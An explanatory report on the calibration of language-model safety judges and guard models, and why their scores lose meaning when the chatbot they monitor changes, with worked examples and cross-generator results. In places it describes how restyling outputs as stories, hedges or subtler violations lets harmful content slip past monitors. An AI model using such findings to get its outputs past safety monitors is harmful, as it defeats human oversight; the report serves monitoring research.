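# Does a language-model judge stay calibrated when the model it judges changes?

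## What does it mean for a compliance judge to be calibrated, and on which outputs?

A compliance judge is a language model that reads another model's output and gives the probability that the output breaks a written rule. Operators use such judges because people cannot read every answer that a chatbot produces. Some judges are general-purpose models working from a prompt, and others are guard models that developers have trained to flag unsafe content. A careful operator checks the judge's probabilities against human labels on a sample of outputs from particular models, tasks and languages. When those models change, the operator has to decide whether the check is still valid.

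### From an answer to a decision

*ShieldGemma* (2024), the paper on a guard model of that name, includes a rule that a chatbot "shall not generate content that expresses, incites, or promotes hate" on grounds such as race, religion or disability. The chatbot, which is the generator, answers a user's message. The judge receives the rule and the answer and returns a score, such as 0.83. The operator blocks answers that score above an upper threshold, passes those below a lower one, and refers the rest to a person.

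Real systems vary this scheme. The filter in *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a small classifier of user prompts in Bangla, refuses a prompt if the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43, and otherwise sends it to review if no class has a probability above 0.55. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) refers a judge's least trustworthy verdicts to people. On three fact-checking rubrics, it flagged 17 to 23% of verdicts and caught 71 to 88% of the judge's errors. OpenAI's guide to its moderation service, *Moderation*, advises developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions.

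The meaning of a judge's score starts to matter when an operator sets a threshold on it. Suppose that letting a violation through does nine times the harm of blocking a harmless answer. If p is the probability of a violation, blocking is the better choice when 9p > 1 − p, or p > 0.1. But if a third of the answers that score 0.08 break the rule, an operator who blocks only scores above 0.1 passes all of them, even though blocking them all would do less harm.

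### Two ways to obtain a score

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every possible next token. If the prompt demands an answer that starts with "Yes" or "No", the probabilities of those two tokens can serve as a score. *Using Foundation Models to Detect Policy Violations with Minimal Supervision* (2023) used the probability of "Yes" directly, because the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" summed to almost 1. The more common formula divides the probability of "Yes" by that sum. With 0.72 on "Yes" and 0.08 on "No", the score is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90. *ShieldGemma* adds two constants to this formula. The first, a temperature, divides the log-likelihoods. The second, α, is added once to the numerator and twice to the denominator, which pulls the score towards one half. With the temperature at 1 and α at 0.1, the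 same answer scores (0.72 + 0.1) / (0.80 + 0.2) = 0.82.

It is easy to read these probabilities badly. The guard model WildGuard does not give its verdict in the first token it generates, as *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) points out, so a script that reads the first token picks up a label with almost no probability on it. The check in that paper is to add up the probability on the two verdict tokens and to treat any total well below 1 as a formatting failure. (The 0.80 in the example above would fail it.)

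A harder problem is that the scores often cluster near 0 or 1. When Qi and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini for verdicts in a structured format, over 99% of the verdict-token probabilities were above 0.999. Reasoning has a similar effect. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes moderation models at Meta that write out their reasoning before the verdict. The reasoning usually contains the conclusion already, so the verdict token's probability measures how well the verdict follows from that one line of reasoning. The operator wants the probability over all the lines of reasoning the model might have produced, so the team samples many and averages. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), which uses a language model to verify an agent's stored memories, records the log-odds (the logarithm of p / (1 − p)) next to the probability,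 because log-odds still separate two scores that both round to 1.

Many providers do not release token probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them, Google's Gemini stopped returning them at version 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations.

The alternative is to ask the judge for a number. This works with any model, but stated numbers cluster on a few round values. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) spreads them out by weighting each possible digit by its probability, but this again requires token probabilities. The wording of the request also matters. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) prompts the judge for its confidence in its own verdict, which differs from the probability of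 a violation. A judge that answers "compliant, 90% confident" has given a violation probability of 0.10, so storing 0.90 as that probability would be an error.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated probabilities are not, or the reverse. Calibration also depends on the prompt. When Hsiao added a warning about overconfidence and a request to argue both sides, GPT-4.1's calibration error on a set of factual-faithfulness tasks fell from 11.2% to 4.4%. So "the judge" has to mean the model together with its prompt and the method of reading the score, and an operator who changes any of them needs to check calibration again.

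### Calibration, and three ways to measure it

A judge is calibrated if, for every score p, a fraction p of the outputs that receive that score break the rule. For example, four in five outputs scored 0.8 should be violations. No finite sample can test this at every value of p, so analysts rely on summary measures. The ten outputs below are invented and include far more violations than most chatbots would produce, to keep the arithmetic short.

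| Output | Score | Breaks the rule? | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | yes | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.95 | yes | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.90 | no | 0.8100 | 2.30 |
| D | 0.80 | yes | 0.0400 | 0.22 |
| E | 0.60 | no | 0.3600 | 0.92 |
| F | 0.40 | yes | 0.3600 | 0.92 |
| G | 0.20 | no | 0.0400 | 0.22 |
| H | 0.10 | no | 0.0100 | 0.11 |
| I | 0.05 | no | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| J | 0.05 | no | 0.0025 | 0.05 |

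Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the outputs into groups of similar score, takes the gap between each group's average score and its share of violations, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. If the scale is cut into thirds, outputs A to D have an average score of 0.90 and a violation share of 0.75, so the gap is 0.15. E and F average 0.50 and one is a violation, so the gap is 0. G to J average 0.10 and none are violations, so the gap is 0.10. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.10.

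That figure depends on the grouping. With two groups split at 0.5, the ECE of the same ten outputs is 0.14. It also depends on which probability is used. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the guard's confidence in whichever label it predicted, so a score of 0.05 counts as 95% confidence in "safe". With this probability and three groups, the ECE for the table is also 0.14, although the calculation is different. ECE figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless both the grouping and the probability match.

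The Brier score is the mean of the squared-error column, 0.163. If the true chance of a violation is p and the judge reports q, the expected squared error is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term is uncertainty that no report can remove, and the first is zero only when q = p, so reporting the true chance gives the lowest expected score. Log loss has the same property. It is −ln(q) for a violation and −ln(1 − q) for a compliant output, and averages 0.49 here. The main difference is that log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Had output C scored 0.999, its squared error would have risen from 0.81 to just under 1, while its log loss would have tripled to 6.9. A score of exactly 1 would have made the log loss infinite, which is why Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, keep all predictions at least one millionth away from 0 and 1.

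A useless judge can still have a good ECE. A judge that scores every output 0.40, the true share of violations in the table, has an ECE of 0 but a Brier score of 0.24, clearly worse than 0.163. For this reason, Afrin and Shihab treat the Brier score and log loss as their main results and ECE as secondary.

### Good ranking does not prove good probabilities

Developers often report how well a judge ranks outputs. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen compliant output, with ties counting half. In the table, the violation scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs of one violation and one compliant output, so the AUROC is 0.875.

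Dividing every score by ten lowers output A to 0.095 and J to 0.005 but keeps the outputs in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.875. The scores are now far too low as probabilities, averaging 0.05 when 40% of the outputs are violations. The ECE rises from 0.10 to 0.35, and the Brier score doubles to 0.34. Afrin and Shihab prove that any strictly increasing map, one that always turns a higher score into a higher score, leaves the AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on which score in each pair is larger. A judge with a high AUROC can therefore be well or badly calibrated.

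Published guards can classify accurately and still be poorly calibrated. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are among the strongest classifiers tested, but their confidence estimates are less reliable than those of the paper's own guard. Liu and colleagues tested WildGuard on prompts written to get around safety training. Its F1 score, which measures the accuracy of the verdicts, was 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's moderation model is well calibrated. Kivlichan's launch post, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, claims that the new scores represent the probability of a violation more accurately. But the evaluation in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports only AUPRC, which measures ranking and so cannot support that claim.

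### Correcting scores and correcting totals

"Calibrating a judge" can mean two things. The first is correcting each score by fitting a function (a recalibration map) that turns raw scores into better probabilities. An operator needs this to decide about a single answer. The second is correcting an estimate of the base rate, the share of a generator's outputs that break the rule. A regulator or a safety team may need only this estimate, and to correct it, it is enough to know how often the judge errs in each direction.

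Sensitivity is the share of violations that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of compliant outputs that it passes. With a threshold of 0.5, the judge in the table flags A to E. It catches three of the four violations (sensitivity 0.75) and passes four of the six compliant outputs (specificity 0.67). It raises five flags, because 4 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.33 = 5. Someone who knows both rates and the number of flags among the ten outputs can solve this equation for the number of violations. The method uses only verdicts, so it can estimate the total well even if the judge's probabilities are poor. Calibrating the probabilities and estimating the total both require a calibration set, a set of outputs with trusted labels.

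In this report, "positive" means a violation, as it does for Liu and colleagues at Meta. Much of the research on judges uses other conventions. The scores in Afrin and Shihab are probabilities that an answer is correct, Hsiao studies faithfulness and quality, and others study which of two answers people prefer. Subtracting a correctness probability from 1 gives an error probability, which leaves the Brier score and log loss unchanged but swaps sensitivity and specificity. A result about correctness may not hold for rule violations, and usually nobody has tested whether it does.

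### Calibrated on which outputs?

Calibration is defined "among the outputs that receive score p", so it depends on which outputs are being judged. Afrin and Shihab call the requirement "local to a distribution, not an intrinsic property of the judge". Suppose that, of the answers that score 0.8, 80 in every 100 from one chatbot break the rule, but only 50 in every 100 from another do. The same judge is then calibrated at that score on the first chatbot and overconfident on the second.

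The measured ECE of a single guard can vary widely between benchmarks. Liu and colleagues found that WildGuard's ECE on user prompts was 4.4% on one benchmark and 33.8% on another. For MD-Judge, a guard that classifies responses, ECE ranged from 7.7% to 17.7%. The benchmarks differ in both their texts and their labelling rules, so these figures do not show what caused the variation, but they do show that an ECE reported for a guard is incomplete unless the data is named.

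Pooling outputs from several generators does not solve this problem. Suppose that half the answers scored 0.8 in a calibration set come from a chatbot whose answers at that score are violations 95% of the time, and half come from a chatbot whose answers at that score are violations 65% of the time. The pooled rate is 80%, so the judge looks calibrated at that score although it is wrong about both chatbots. If the operator retires the first chatbot, answers scored 0.8 will be violations only 65% of the time. The outputs used to check calibration are the source, and the outputs the judge now has to score are the target. A calibration result carries over from source to target only if a given score corresponds to the same violation rate on both.

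## Why can a new generator make a calibrated judge wrong?

Suppose an operator replaces the chatbot behind a service but keeps the judge's model, prompt and threshold the same. For simplicity, suppose the judge only flags or passes each output. With the old chatbot, 20% of outputs broke the rule, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.9. Of every 1,000 outputs, the judge flagged 180 of the 200 violations and 80 of the 800 compliant outputs, so the probability that a flagged output was a violation was 180 / 260 = 0.69.

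Two other generators could replace the first. The second breaks the rule in only 2% of outputs, but its violations and compliant answers look like the first generator's, so the judge errs at the same rates as before. The third still breaks the rule in 20% of outputs, but its violations are subtler, and the judge catches only 60% of them.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Old generator | Second generator | Third generator |
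|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 200 | 20 | 200 |
| Violations flagged | 180 | 18 | 120 |
| Compliant outputs flagged | 80 | 98 | 80 |
| Chance that a flagged output is a violation | 0.69 | 0.155 | 0.60 |
| Chance that a passed output is a violation | 2.7% | 0.2% | 10% |

With the second generator, fewer than one in six flagged outputs contain a real violation, down from two in three. With the third, flags are correct nearly as often as before, but the passed outputs contain 80 violations, up from 20. An operator who reviews only flagged outputs would soon notice the increase in false flags but might never notice the increase in missed violations.

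### What each kind of shift holds fixed

Statisticians classify such changes by what stays the same. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) defines label shift as a change in the base rate while violations and compliant outputs each look the same as before. The second generator is an example of pure label shift.

Label shift changes the odds of a violation, p / (1 − p), by the same multiple at every score. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an output with a given score is a violation equal the base-rate odds times a factor that depends only on how often violations and compliant outputs receive that score. Label shift changes the base-rate odds but not this factor. Here the base-rate odds are divided by 12.25, falling from 0.25 to 0.0204. The odds that a flagged output is a violation therefore fall from 2.25 to 0.18, a probability of 0.155. If the judge gave graded scores,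 an output with a previously calibrated score of 0.80 (odds of 4) would now be a violation about one time in four. An operator who knew the new base rate could correct the scores with the same arithmetic.

The third generator is a case of conditional shift, in which the same verdict corresponds to a different chance of violation even though the base rate is unchanged. The odds of violation after a flag fall by a third, from 2.25 to 1.5, while the odds after a pass quadruple, so multiplying both by the same factor cannot correct them.

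Covariate shift means that the mix of outputs changes but the chance that a given output breaks the rule does not. In one sense, almost every change of generator is a covariate shift. If a rule is clear and the text contains everything relevant, the text alone determines whether it breaks the rule, whichever model wrote it. Tasche notes that when the observed features determine the label in this way, covariate shift holds between any two distributions. But an operator who relies on a judge sees a score instead of the text, and Tasche also proves that covariate shift can fail to hold after information is reduced like this.

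The third generator shows how that happens. Suppose 160 of the old generator's 200 violations were blunt and 40 were subtle, and the judge flagged 156 of the blunt ones and 24 of the subtle ones, or 180 in all. The third generator writes only subtle violations, and the judge still flags 60% of them. Any given text would get the same label and verdict as before, but the new mix of violations changes how likely a flagged text is to be a violation, and how likely a passed text is to be one.

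Tasche also shows that covariate shift carries over from text to score, for every new mix of the kinds of text in the source, if and only if the chance of a violation given the score equals the chance given the full text. When the text determines the label, the chance given the text is always 0 or 1, so only a judge whose scores perfectly separate violations from compliant outputs meets this condition. An imperfect judge may still stay calibrated on a particular new generator, but covariate shift does not guarantee it. Label shift, by contrast, always carries over to the scores. If the text of violations and the text of compliant outputs are each distributed as before, their scores are too, so the judge's error rates do not change.

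### Two assumptions that cannot both hold

Without labels from the new generator, an operator has to assume that something has stayed fixed, such as the judge's error rates or the meaning of its score. Either assumption can be described as "the judge has not changed," but if the judge makes mistakes and base rates differ between the generators, the two assumptions can't both be true.

The best-known proof comes from criminal justice. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied COMPAS, a score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. If π is the base rate and v is the chance that a flagged case is a true positive, then

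1 − specificity = π / (1 − π) × (1 − v) / v × sensitivity.

For the old generator, the right-hand side is 0.25 × 0.444 × 0.9 = 0.10, which matches the judge's false-alarm rate. If the base rate drops to 2% while v stays at 0.69 and sensitivity at 0.9, the right-hand side falls to 0.008, so a flag could keep its meaning only if the judge's specificity rose from 0.90 to 0.992. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) shows this in general: when base rates differ, sensitivity and v can both stay the same only if the false-alarm rate differs. In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. A high-risk label implied about the same chance of reoffending in both groups, so their error rates had to differ. The theorem in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) covers graded scores as well as verdicts, so using scores instead doesn't avoid the problem.

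The assumption of fixed meaning cannot hold for the second generator. If 69% of flagged outputs and 2.7% of passed outputs were violations, the overall violation rate would have to be between 2.7% and 69%, but it is 2%.

When the base rate falls to 10%, either the judge's error rates or the probability of a violation given each verdict could stay fixed. If the error rates stay fixed, a flagged output would have a 50% chance of being a violation and a passed output a 1.2% chance. If the probabilities stay fixed, sensitivity would have to fall to 0.76 and specificity rise to 0.96. Which one stays fixed depends on how the violations were reduced. If training replaced a random half of them with ordinary compliant answers, the error rates stay fixed. If the operator instead keeps the old generator and randomly discards 169 of the 260 flagged outputs in a set of 1,000, about 10% of the remaining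 831 are violations, and flagged and passed outputs are each as likely to be violations as before.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the judge's error rates are fixed, because evaluators commonly use the same judge and prompting strategy on both sets of outputs. This is a weak reason, since the judge and prompt are also the same for the third generator, and sensitivity still drops by a third. The paper acknowledges in its limitations that response length, style or prompt type could break the assumption.

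In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) start by assuming that a judge's score means the same thing for every generator. They fit a map from score to outcome on one generator, apply it to others, and test it on each with a small labelled sample. The test is lenient because the map passes if its errors average to zero over a generator's outputs, so errors at high and low scores can cancel. Even so, the map failed for one generator, which was deliberately unhelpful. They stress that this can happen even when the prompts are identical, because a new generator can produce a different kind of response and the judge may be biased for or against it.

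For a compliance judge, assuming fixed error rates is the better starting point when violations have become rarer and nothing else has changed. But a new generator usually changes more than how often violations occur.

### What a new generator changes

Safety training can change a generator's answers in several ways at once. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI stopped training its models mainly to refuse and began to reward answers that are as helpful as its policy allows. The reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a severe violation gets zero, while a safe, partial answer can still get a high reward. When a user asked for the electrical details of igniting a pyrotechnic compound at a distance, the older model o3 worked them out. GPT-5 declined to give the figures but offered safety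 standards and a checklist for suppliers.

Human reviewers rated 85% of o3's answers safe and 90% of those from GPT-5's reasoning version. The remaining failures were also milder. On prompts about biological risks, the share of unsafe answers with moderate or high potential for harm fell from 42.7% to 14.7%. This combines the changes in the example's second and third generators, since violations were fewer and probably less obvious. The compliant answers changed too, with partial answers that stay within the policy replacing flat refusals, which are easy to pass. A judge calibrated on o3 would probably lose both sensitivity and specificity on GPT-5, but Yuan and colleagues do not report a fixed judge's error rates on each model. OpenAI also revised its policy on illicit behaviour, so the correct label for some answers may have changed even where the wording did not, which would violate even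 the covariate shift assumption.

Partial compliance is also hard to judge because it often comes with hedges. *Style Over Substance* (2026) found that putting one set of hedges around otherwise unchanged replies flipped 19.9% of one judge's verdicts but only 0.4 to 3.5% of other judges'.

A change in style can make a judge wrong even when the content stays the same. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers in several styles. Turning them into stories raised the share of missed violations by 0.24 for the judge from the HarmBench benchmark, by 0.20 for ShieldGemma and by 0.12 for WildGuard, with almost no effect on human judgments. The largest increase is close to the drop of 0.30 in the example. The direction of the effect is hard to predict, though. The story style made Meta's Llama Guard raise more false alarms, while bullet points slightly improved every judge's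 accuracy.

Length seems to bias judges less when they assess safety than when they assess general quality. Landesberg and Narayan observe that judges often favour longer responses whatever their quality. But *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested 11 judges on pairs of answers compared for safety, and extra wordiness shifted every judge's preferences by less than 2.5%. Apologetic wording shifted nine of them by more than 2%, and five by more than 10%. However, the test kept the content of the answers constant. A generator that writes longer answers usually adds content too, and any of that content could break the rule.

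The mix of subjects has a similar effect to the mix of blunt and subtle violations. Suppose a judge is more reliable on hate speech than on medical advice. If the new chatbot answers more medical questions, the judge's overall error rates change even though its error rates within each subject stay the same. The base rate may change too.

| Change in the generator | Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | What is visible without labels |
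|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer violations of the same kinds | falls | same | same | a lower flag rate |
| Subtler violations | may not move | usually falls | same | perhaps a lower flag rate |
| Partial answers instead of refusals | may fall | may fall | may fall | fewer refusals |
| New style, hedges or apologies | same | either way | either way | the wording |
| Longer answers with more content | may rise | either way | either way | the length |
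| Other subjects | either way | either way | either way | the subjects |

These changes usually happen together. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses the term "model shift" for the loss of reliability when people validate a judge on one model's outputs and apply it to another's. The size of that loss has to be measured.

### What an operator can see without labels

The last column of the table lists changes that anyone can count in unlabelled outputs. Measuring the base rate, sensitivity and specificity requires labels that show which outputs break the rule.

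The flag rate, the most tempting substitute, does not show whether the judge's error rates have changed. It was 26% for the old generator, and is 11.6% for the second and 20% for the third. But a flag rate of 20% would also result if the judge's error rates had stayed the same and the base rate had fallen to 12.5%. In that case, only 1.6% of the passed outputs would be violations, compared with 10% for the third generator. The flag rate can also stay at 26% when the judge's error rates change. This would happen if a generator broke the rule in 32% of its outputs and its violations were as subtle as the third generator's.

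Unlabelled data can sometimes show that a judge's error rates have changed. A judge with a specificity of 0.9 flags 10% of compliant outputs and a larger share of violations, so it should flag at least 10% of all outputs. A flag rate of 6% in a large sample would show that the error rates had changed. If the judge gives graded scores, the operator can compare the whole distribution of scores. Landesberg and Narayan measure the overlap between two generators' score distributions without labels, but they still use labelled outputs to test what the scores mean.

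Even identical score distributions on the source and the target would not show that the judge is still calibrated. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a judge that gives half of all outputs a score of 0.25 and half a score of 0.75. The scores are calibrated on the source and on one possible target. On another target, three quarters of the outputs scored 0.25 are violations, as are a quarter of those scored 0.75. In all three cases, half of the outputs are violations and the score distribution is the same, but the average calibration error is 0 on the first target and 0.5 on the second.

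A second proof in the same paper extends the point about detecting the problem to repairing it. Suppose two targets have identical texts and scores, but a quarter of the outputs are violations in one and three quarters in the other. This can happen when the text alone doesn't determine the label, which might depend on context that the judge never receives. Any method using labelled source data and unlabelled target data must give the same probability in both cases, so it will be off by at least 0.25 in at least one of them.

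## How much does calibration differ from one generator to another?

In 2024, Liu and colleagues measured the ECE of nine guard models on the outputs of each of ten chatbots. WildGuard's ECE ranged from 9.2% on Qwen to 37.3% on Koala, and Llama-Guard's from 10.5% on Llama 2 to 49.4% on Solar. Taken at face value, these figures imply that Llama-Guard's ECE would grow almost fivefold if an operator switched from Llama 2 to Solar.

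The outputs were answers to jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around safety training), with human labels from the HarmBench benchmark. The team split the set by generator and dropped the generators with very few outputs, which left 540 outputs. These are the ECE figures, in percent, for five of the guards:

| Generator | Outputs | Llama-Guard | Llama-Guard 3 | Aegis (permissive) | MD-Judge | WildGuard |
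|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 | 64 | 26.9 | 33.7 | 22.8 | 22.4 | 22.1 |
| Qwen | 62 | 23.0 | 17.1 | 17.4 | 14.4 | 9.2 |
| Solar | 45 | 49.4 | 31.0 | 28.3 | 19.3 | 15.5 |
| Llama 2 | 69 | 10.5 | 27.4 | 23.6 | 24.1 | 17.0 |
| Vicuna | 68 | 28.0 | 20.5 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 11.2 |
| Orca 2 | 65 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 28.2 | 16.7 | 20.1 |
| Koala | 59 | 27.4 | 36.5 | 32.1 | 26.2 | 37.3 |
| OpenChat | 38 | 40.3 | 34.2 | 35.5 | 25.5 | 25.4 |
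| Starling | 37 | 46.3 | 27.6 | 36.3 | 26.0 | 18.6 |
| Zephyr | 33 | 38.5 | 23.1 | 25.7 | 17.9 | 21.3 |
| Average of the ten | | 31.7 | 27.8 | 27.6 | 21.2 | 19.8 |
| Whole set, pooled | 602 | 30.8 | 20.8 | 12.1 | 12.9 | 13.1 |

### How much of the spread is chance?

With only 33 to 69 outputs per generator, some of this spread must be noise. If a guard gives the right verdict 80% of the time, its measured ECE on 54 outputs, the average subset size, would have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. If the guard were equally well calibrated on ten generators, the gap between its highest and lowest measured ECE would typically be about 17 points, and would exceed 24 points about one time in twenty.

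For five of the nine guards, the gap is between 12 and 20 points, so chance could explain all of it. The other four gaps are larger than chance would plausibly produce: 27 points for HarmBench's Mistral-based judge, 28 for WildGuard, 34 for Llama-Guard 2 and 39 for Llama-Guard. These calculations are rough. All the guards also judged the same texts, so the four large gaps are not independent findings.

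Small samples also raise ECE, because the measure counts a gap in either direction as error. A perfectly calibrated guard whose confidence was spread evenly between 50% and 100% would show an ECE of about 12% on 54 outputs and about 4% on 540. If its confidence were always around 97%, its ECE on 54 outputs would be about 2%.

The last two rows of the table help separate this inflation from real differences. Llama-Guard's ECE is about the same whether it is averaged over generators or computed on the pooled set, which suggests that its errors are in the same direction on most generators. For the permissive version of Aegis, the average is 27.6% but the pooled ECE is 12.1%. Small subsets might raise a true error of 12% to about 17%, but hardly to 27.6%. The rest of the gap is probably there because the guard is overconfident on some generators and underconfident on others, and these errors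 cancel in the pooled set.

This comparison is tentative because two of its figures are inconsistent. For HarmBench's Llama-based judge, the pooled ECE (27.1%) is higher than the average over generators (20.1%), but pooling cannot raise ECE above the generators' weighted average when the score groups are the same. The pooled set contains 62 extra outputs, but their ECE would have to be over 90% to explain the difference.

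### Are some generators harder for every judge?

Seven of the nine guards had their lowest ECE on Qwen's outputs, and the other two had their second lowest. No generator was consistently the worst. On Llama 2's outputs, Llama-Guard had its lowest ECE, but the defensive version of Aegis had its highest, 40.8%. An operator therefore cannot assume that a judge will be well calibrated on a generator because another judge is.

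A judge can be well calibrated on a generator and still miss its violations. Llama-Guard's F1 score was also lowest on Llama 2, at 44.4%. If Llama 2 seldom produced violations in response to the jailbreak prompts, a guard that confidently passed nearly everything would have had a low ECE there while missing most of the few violations. This explanation is a guess, because Liu and colleagues do not report how many violations each generator produced.

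They suggest that the variation comes from the guards' training data. Aegis learned from Mistral's responses and Llama-Guard from those of Meta's own Llama checkpoints, while the HarmBench judges and WildGuard learned from a wider mix of generators. The guards trained on the wider mix do have lower average errors, at 19 to 20%, compared with 25 to 32% for the Aegis and Llama-Guard models. But WildGuard's ECE varies more between generators than either Aegis model's, so varied training data seems to have lowered the error without making it more even. The HarmBench judges also had an advantage, since the test outputs came from HarmBench's own validation set.

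The generators did not all answer the same prompts, as the unequal subset sizes show, so some of the differences between them may be due to the prompts or attacks.

The same paper's results on whole benchmarks are less noisy. The four benchmarks of chatbot responses contain 596 to 2,000 outputs each, so chance should move an ECE by only a percentage point or two. Yet across these benchmarks, WildGuard's ECE ranged from 12.8% to 23.3%, and the ECE of HarmBench's Llama-based judge ranged from 15.1% to 52.5%.

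Two of these benchmarks, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, come close to a comparison of generators. They share their prompts, but BeaverTails uses responses from one Alpaca model and SafeRLHF uses responses from three. WildGuard's ECE was almost identical on both (23.2% and 23.3%). Llama-Guard 3's ECE was lower on SafeRLHF (25.3%) than on BeaverTails (32.3%), while the defensive Aegis's was higher on SafeRLHF (30.9%) than on BeaverTails (18.1%). The benchmarks also use different lists of harm categories, which may have contributed to these differences.

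### Do current judges vary as much?

The generators in that study date from the time of Llama 2, so its figures may not apply to current judges. Results for newer judges look better. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) measured calibration in predicting which of two answers people prefer, and found ECEs between 1.9% and 13.2%, including 7.5% for GPT-5.6 without reasoning and 8.7% for Claude Opus. But these figures pool several benchmarks and aren't broken down by generator.

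Many recent validations combine results from different generators, which can hide differences between them. For *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), two people checked Claude Opus 4.7's verdicts on 100 outputs from five generators. One agreed with 95% of the verdicts and the other with 96%. If each generator supplied 20 outputs and all five disagreements behind the 95% figure involved the same generator, agreement for that generator would be only 75%. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compares GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and other judges by error rates averaged over three sets of generator outputs.

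*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) breaks down its judge's errors by domain, not by generator. It also shows that human labels can be wrong. Reviewers who saw neither verdict rechecked the 84 responses on which the judge and the first human label disagreed, and they agreed with the judge on 18. They did not recheck the responses on which the judge and the first label agreed, so any mistakes the two shared stayed in the data.

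*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports results by generator, although its judges mark answers right or wrong instead of checking a rule. On the same set of mathematics questions, Gemma 3 answered 73.8% correctly and Qwen 2.5 answered 73.5%. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates were 77.6% and 82.2%. It overstated Gemma's accuracy by about 4 points and Qwen's by about 9, so Qwen appeared clearly ahead when the two were almost equal. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, understated Gemma 3's accuracy by 3 points and overstated Qwen's by 1.

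Even with the same judge and generator, the bias changed with the subject. Mistral Large overstated Gemma 3's accuracy in mathematics but understated it by almost 7 points in another subject. A correction based on the mathematics answers would have lowered the estimate there, which was already too low.

### Near-random accuracy on outputs that another judge had flagged

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) reports the most alarming recent results on safety judges. The study ran five kinds of attack on four open models (Gemma 3 in two sizes, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 32B), using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. It then compared human labels with the verdicts of four judges: Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's Llama-based judge, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. On a set in which half the outputs were harmful, the judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a caption.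 A judge that gave every output the same verdict would score 50%.

Other numbers in the paper conflict too. The abstract gives 6,642 human labels and the introduction 6,442. The first is probably right, because the team's 2,370 labels and the hired workers' 4,272 add up to it. The paper also reverses two percentages, describing 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The counts fit the rest of the paper, since a balanced set of 2,746 outputs needs 1,373 harmful ones.

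How the team chose outputs to label matters more than these slips. Most attacks fail, so labelling everything would have spent the budget on obvious refusals. The team first ran another judge, StrongREJECT, and sent human labellers only the outputs it scored above 0.5. About four in five of those outputs were harmless, so the four judges were tested largely on outputs that had already misled a similar judge.

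Suppose one judge screens 10,000 outputs, 250 of which are violations, and flags 1,000 of the outputs. Suppose also that a second judge makes many of the same mistakes.

| | First judge flags | First judge passes | All outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 220 | 30 | 250 |
| Violations that the second judge flags | 140 | 10 | 150 |
| Compliant outputs | 780 | 8,970 | 9,750 |
| Compliant outputs that the second judge passes | 280 | 8,800 | 9,080 |
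| Second judge's sensitivity | 64% | 33% | 60% |
| Second judge's specificity | 36% | 98% | 93% |

The second judge would be right 77% of the time on a balanced sample of all outputs, but it would do no better than chance (50%) on a balanced sample of the outputs that the first judge flagged.

The judges in the study tended to make the same mistakes. When three of the four judges were wrong about an output, the fourth was much less accurate than usual, with an accuracy of 17% in one case. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) found a similar contrast between hard and typical cases for a judge of database queries. The judge's agreement with human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.04 on hard cases and 0.42 on typical ones.

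*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested judges only on outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged, so its result is most relevant to operators who ask a second judge to confirm the first one's flags. It does not describe a judge's accuracy on everything a chatbot writes. Because nobody labelled the outputs that StrongREJECT passed, the study also cannot show how many violations StrongREJECT missed.

Accuracy also depended on the generator. On answers to harmful requests sent unmodified, HarmBench's judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the larger Gemma model. Each combination of generator and attack averages about 137 outputs in the balanced set, so this 13-point difference is only about twice its standard error. The paper also singles it out from many possible comparisons. Averaged over judges and attacks, outputs from the smaller generators were slightly harder to judge than those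 from the larger ones.

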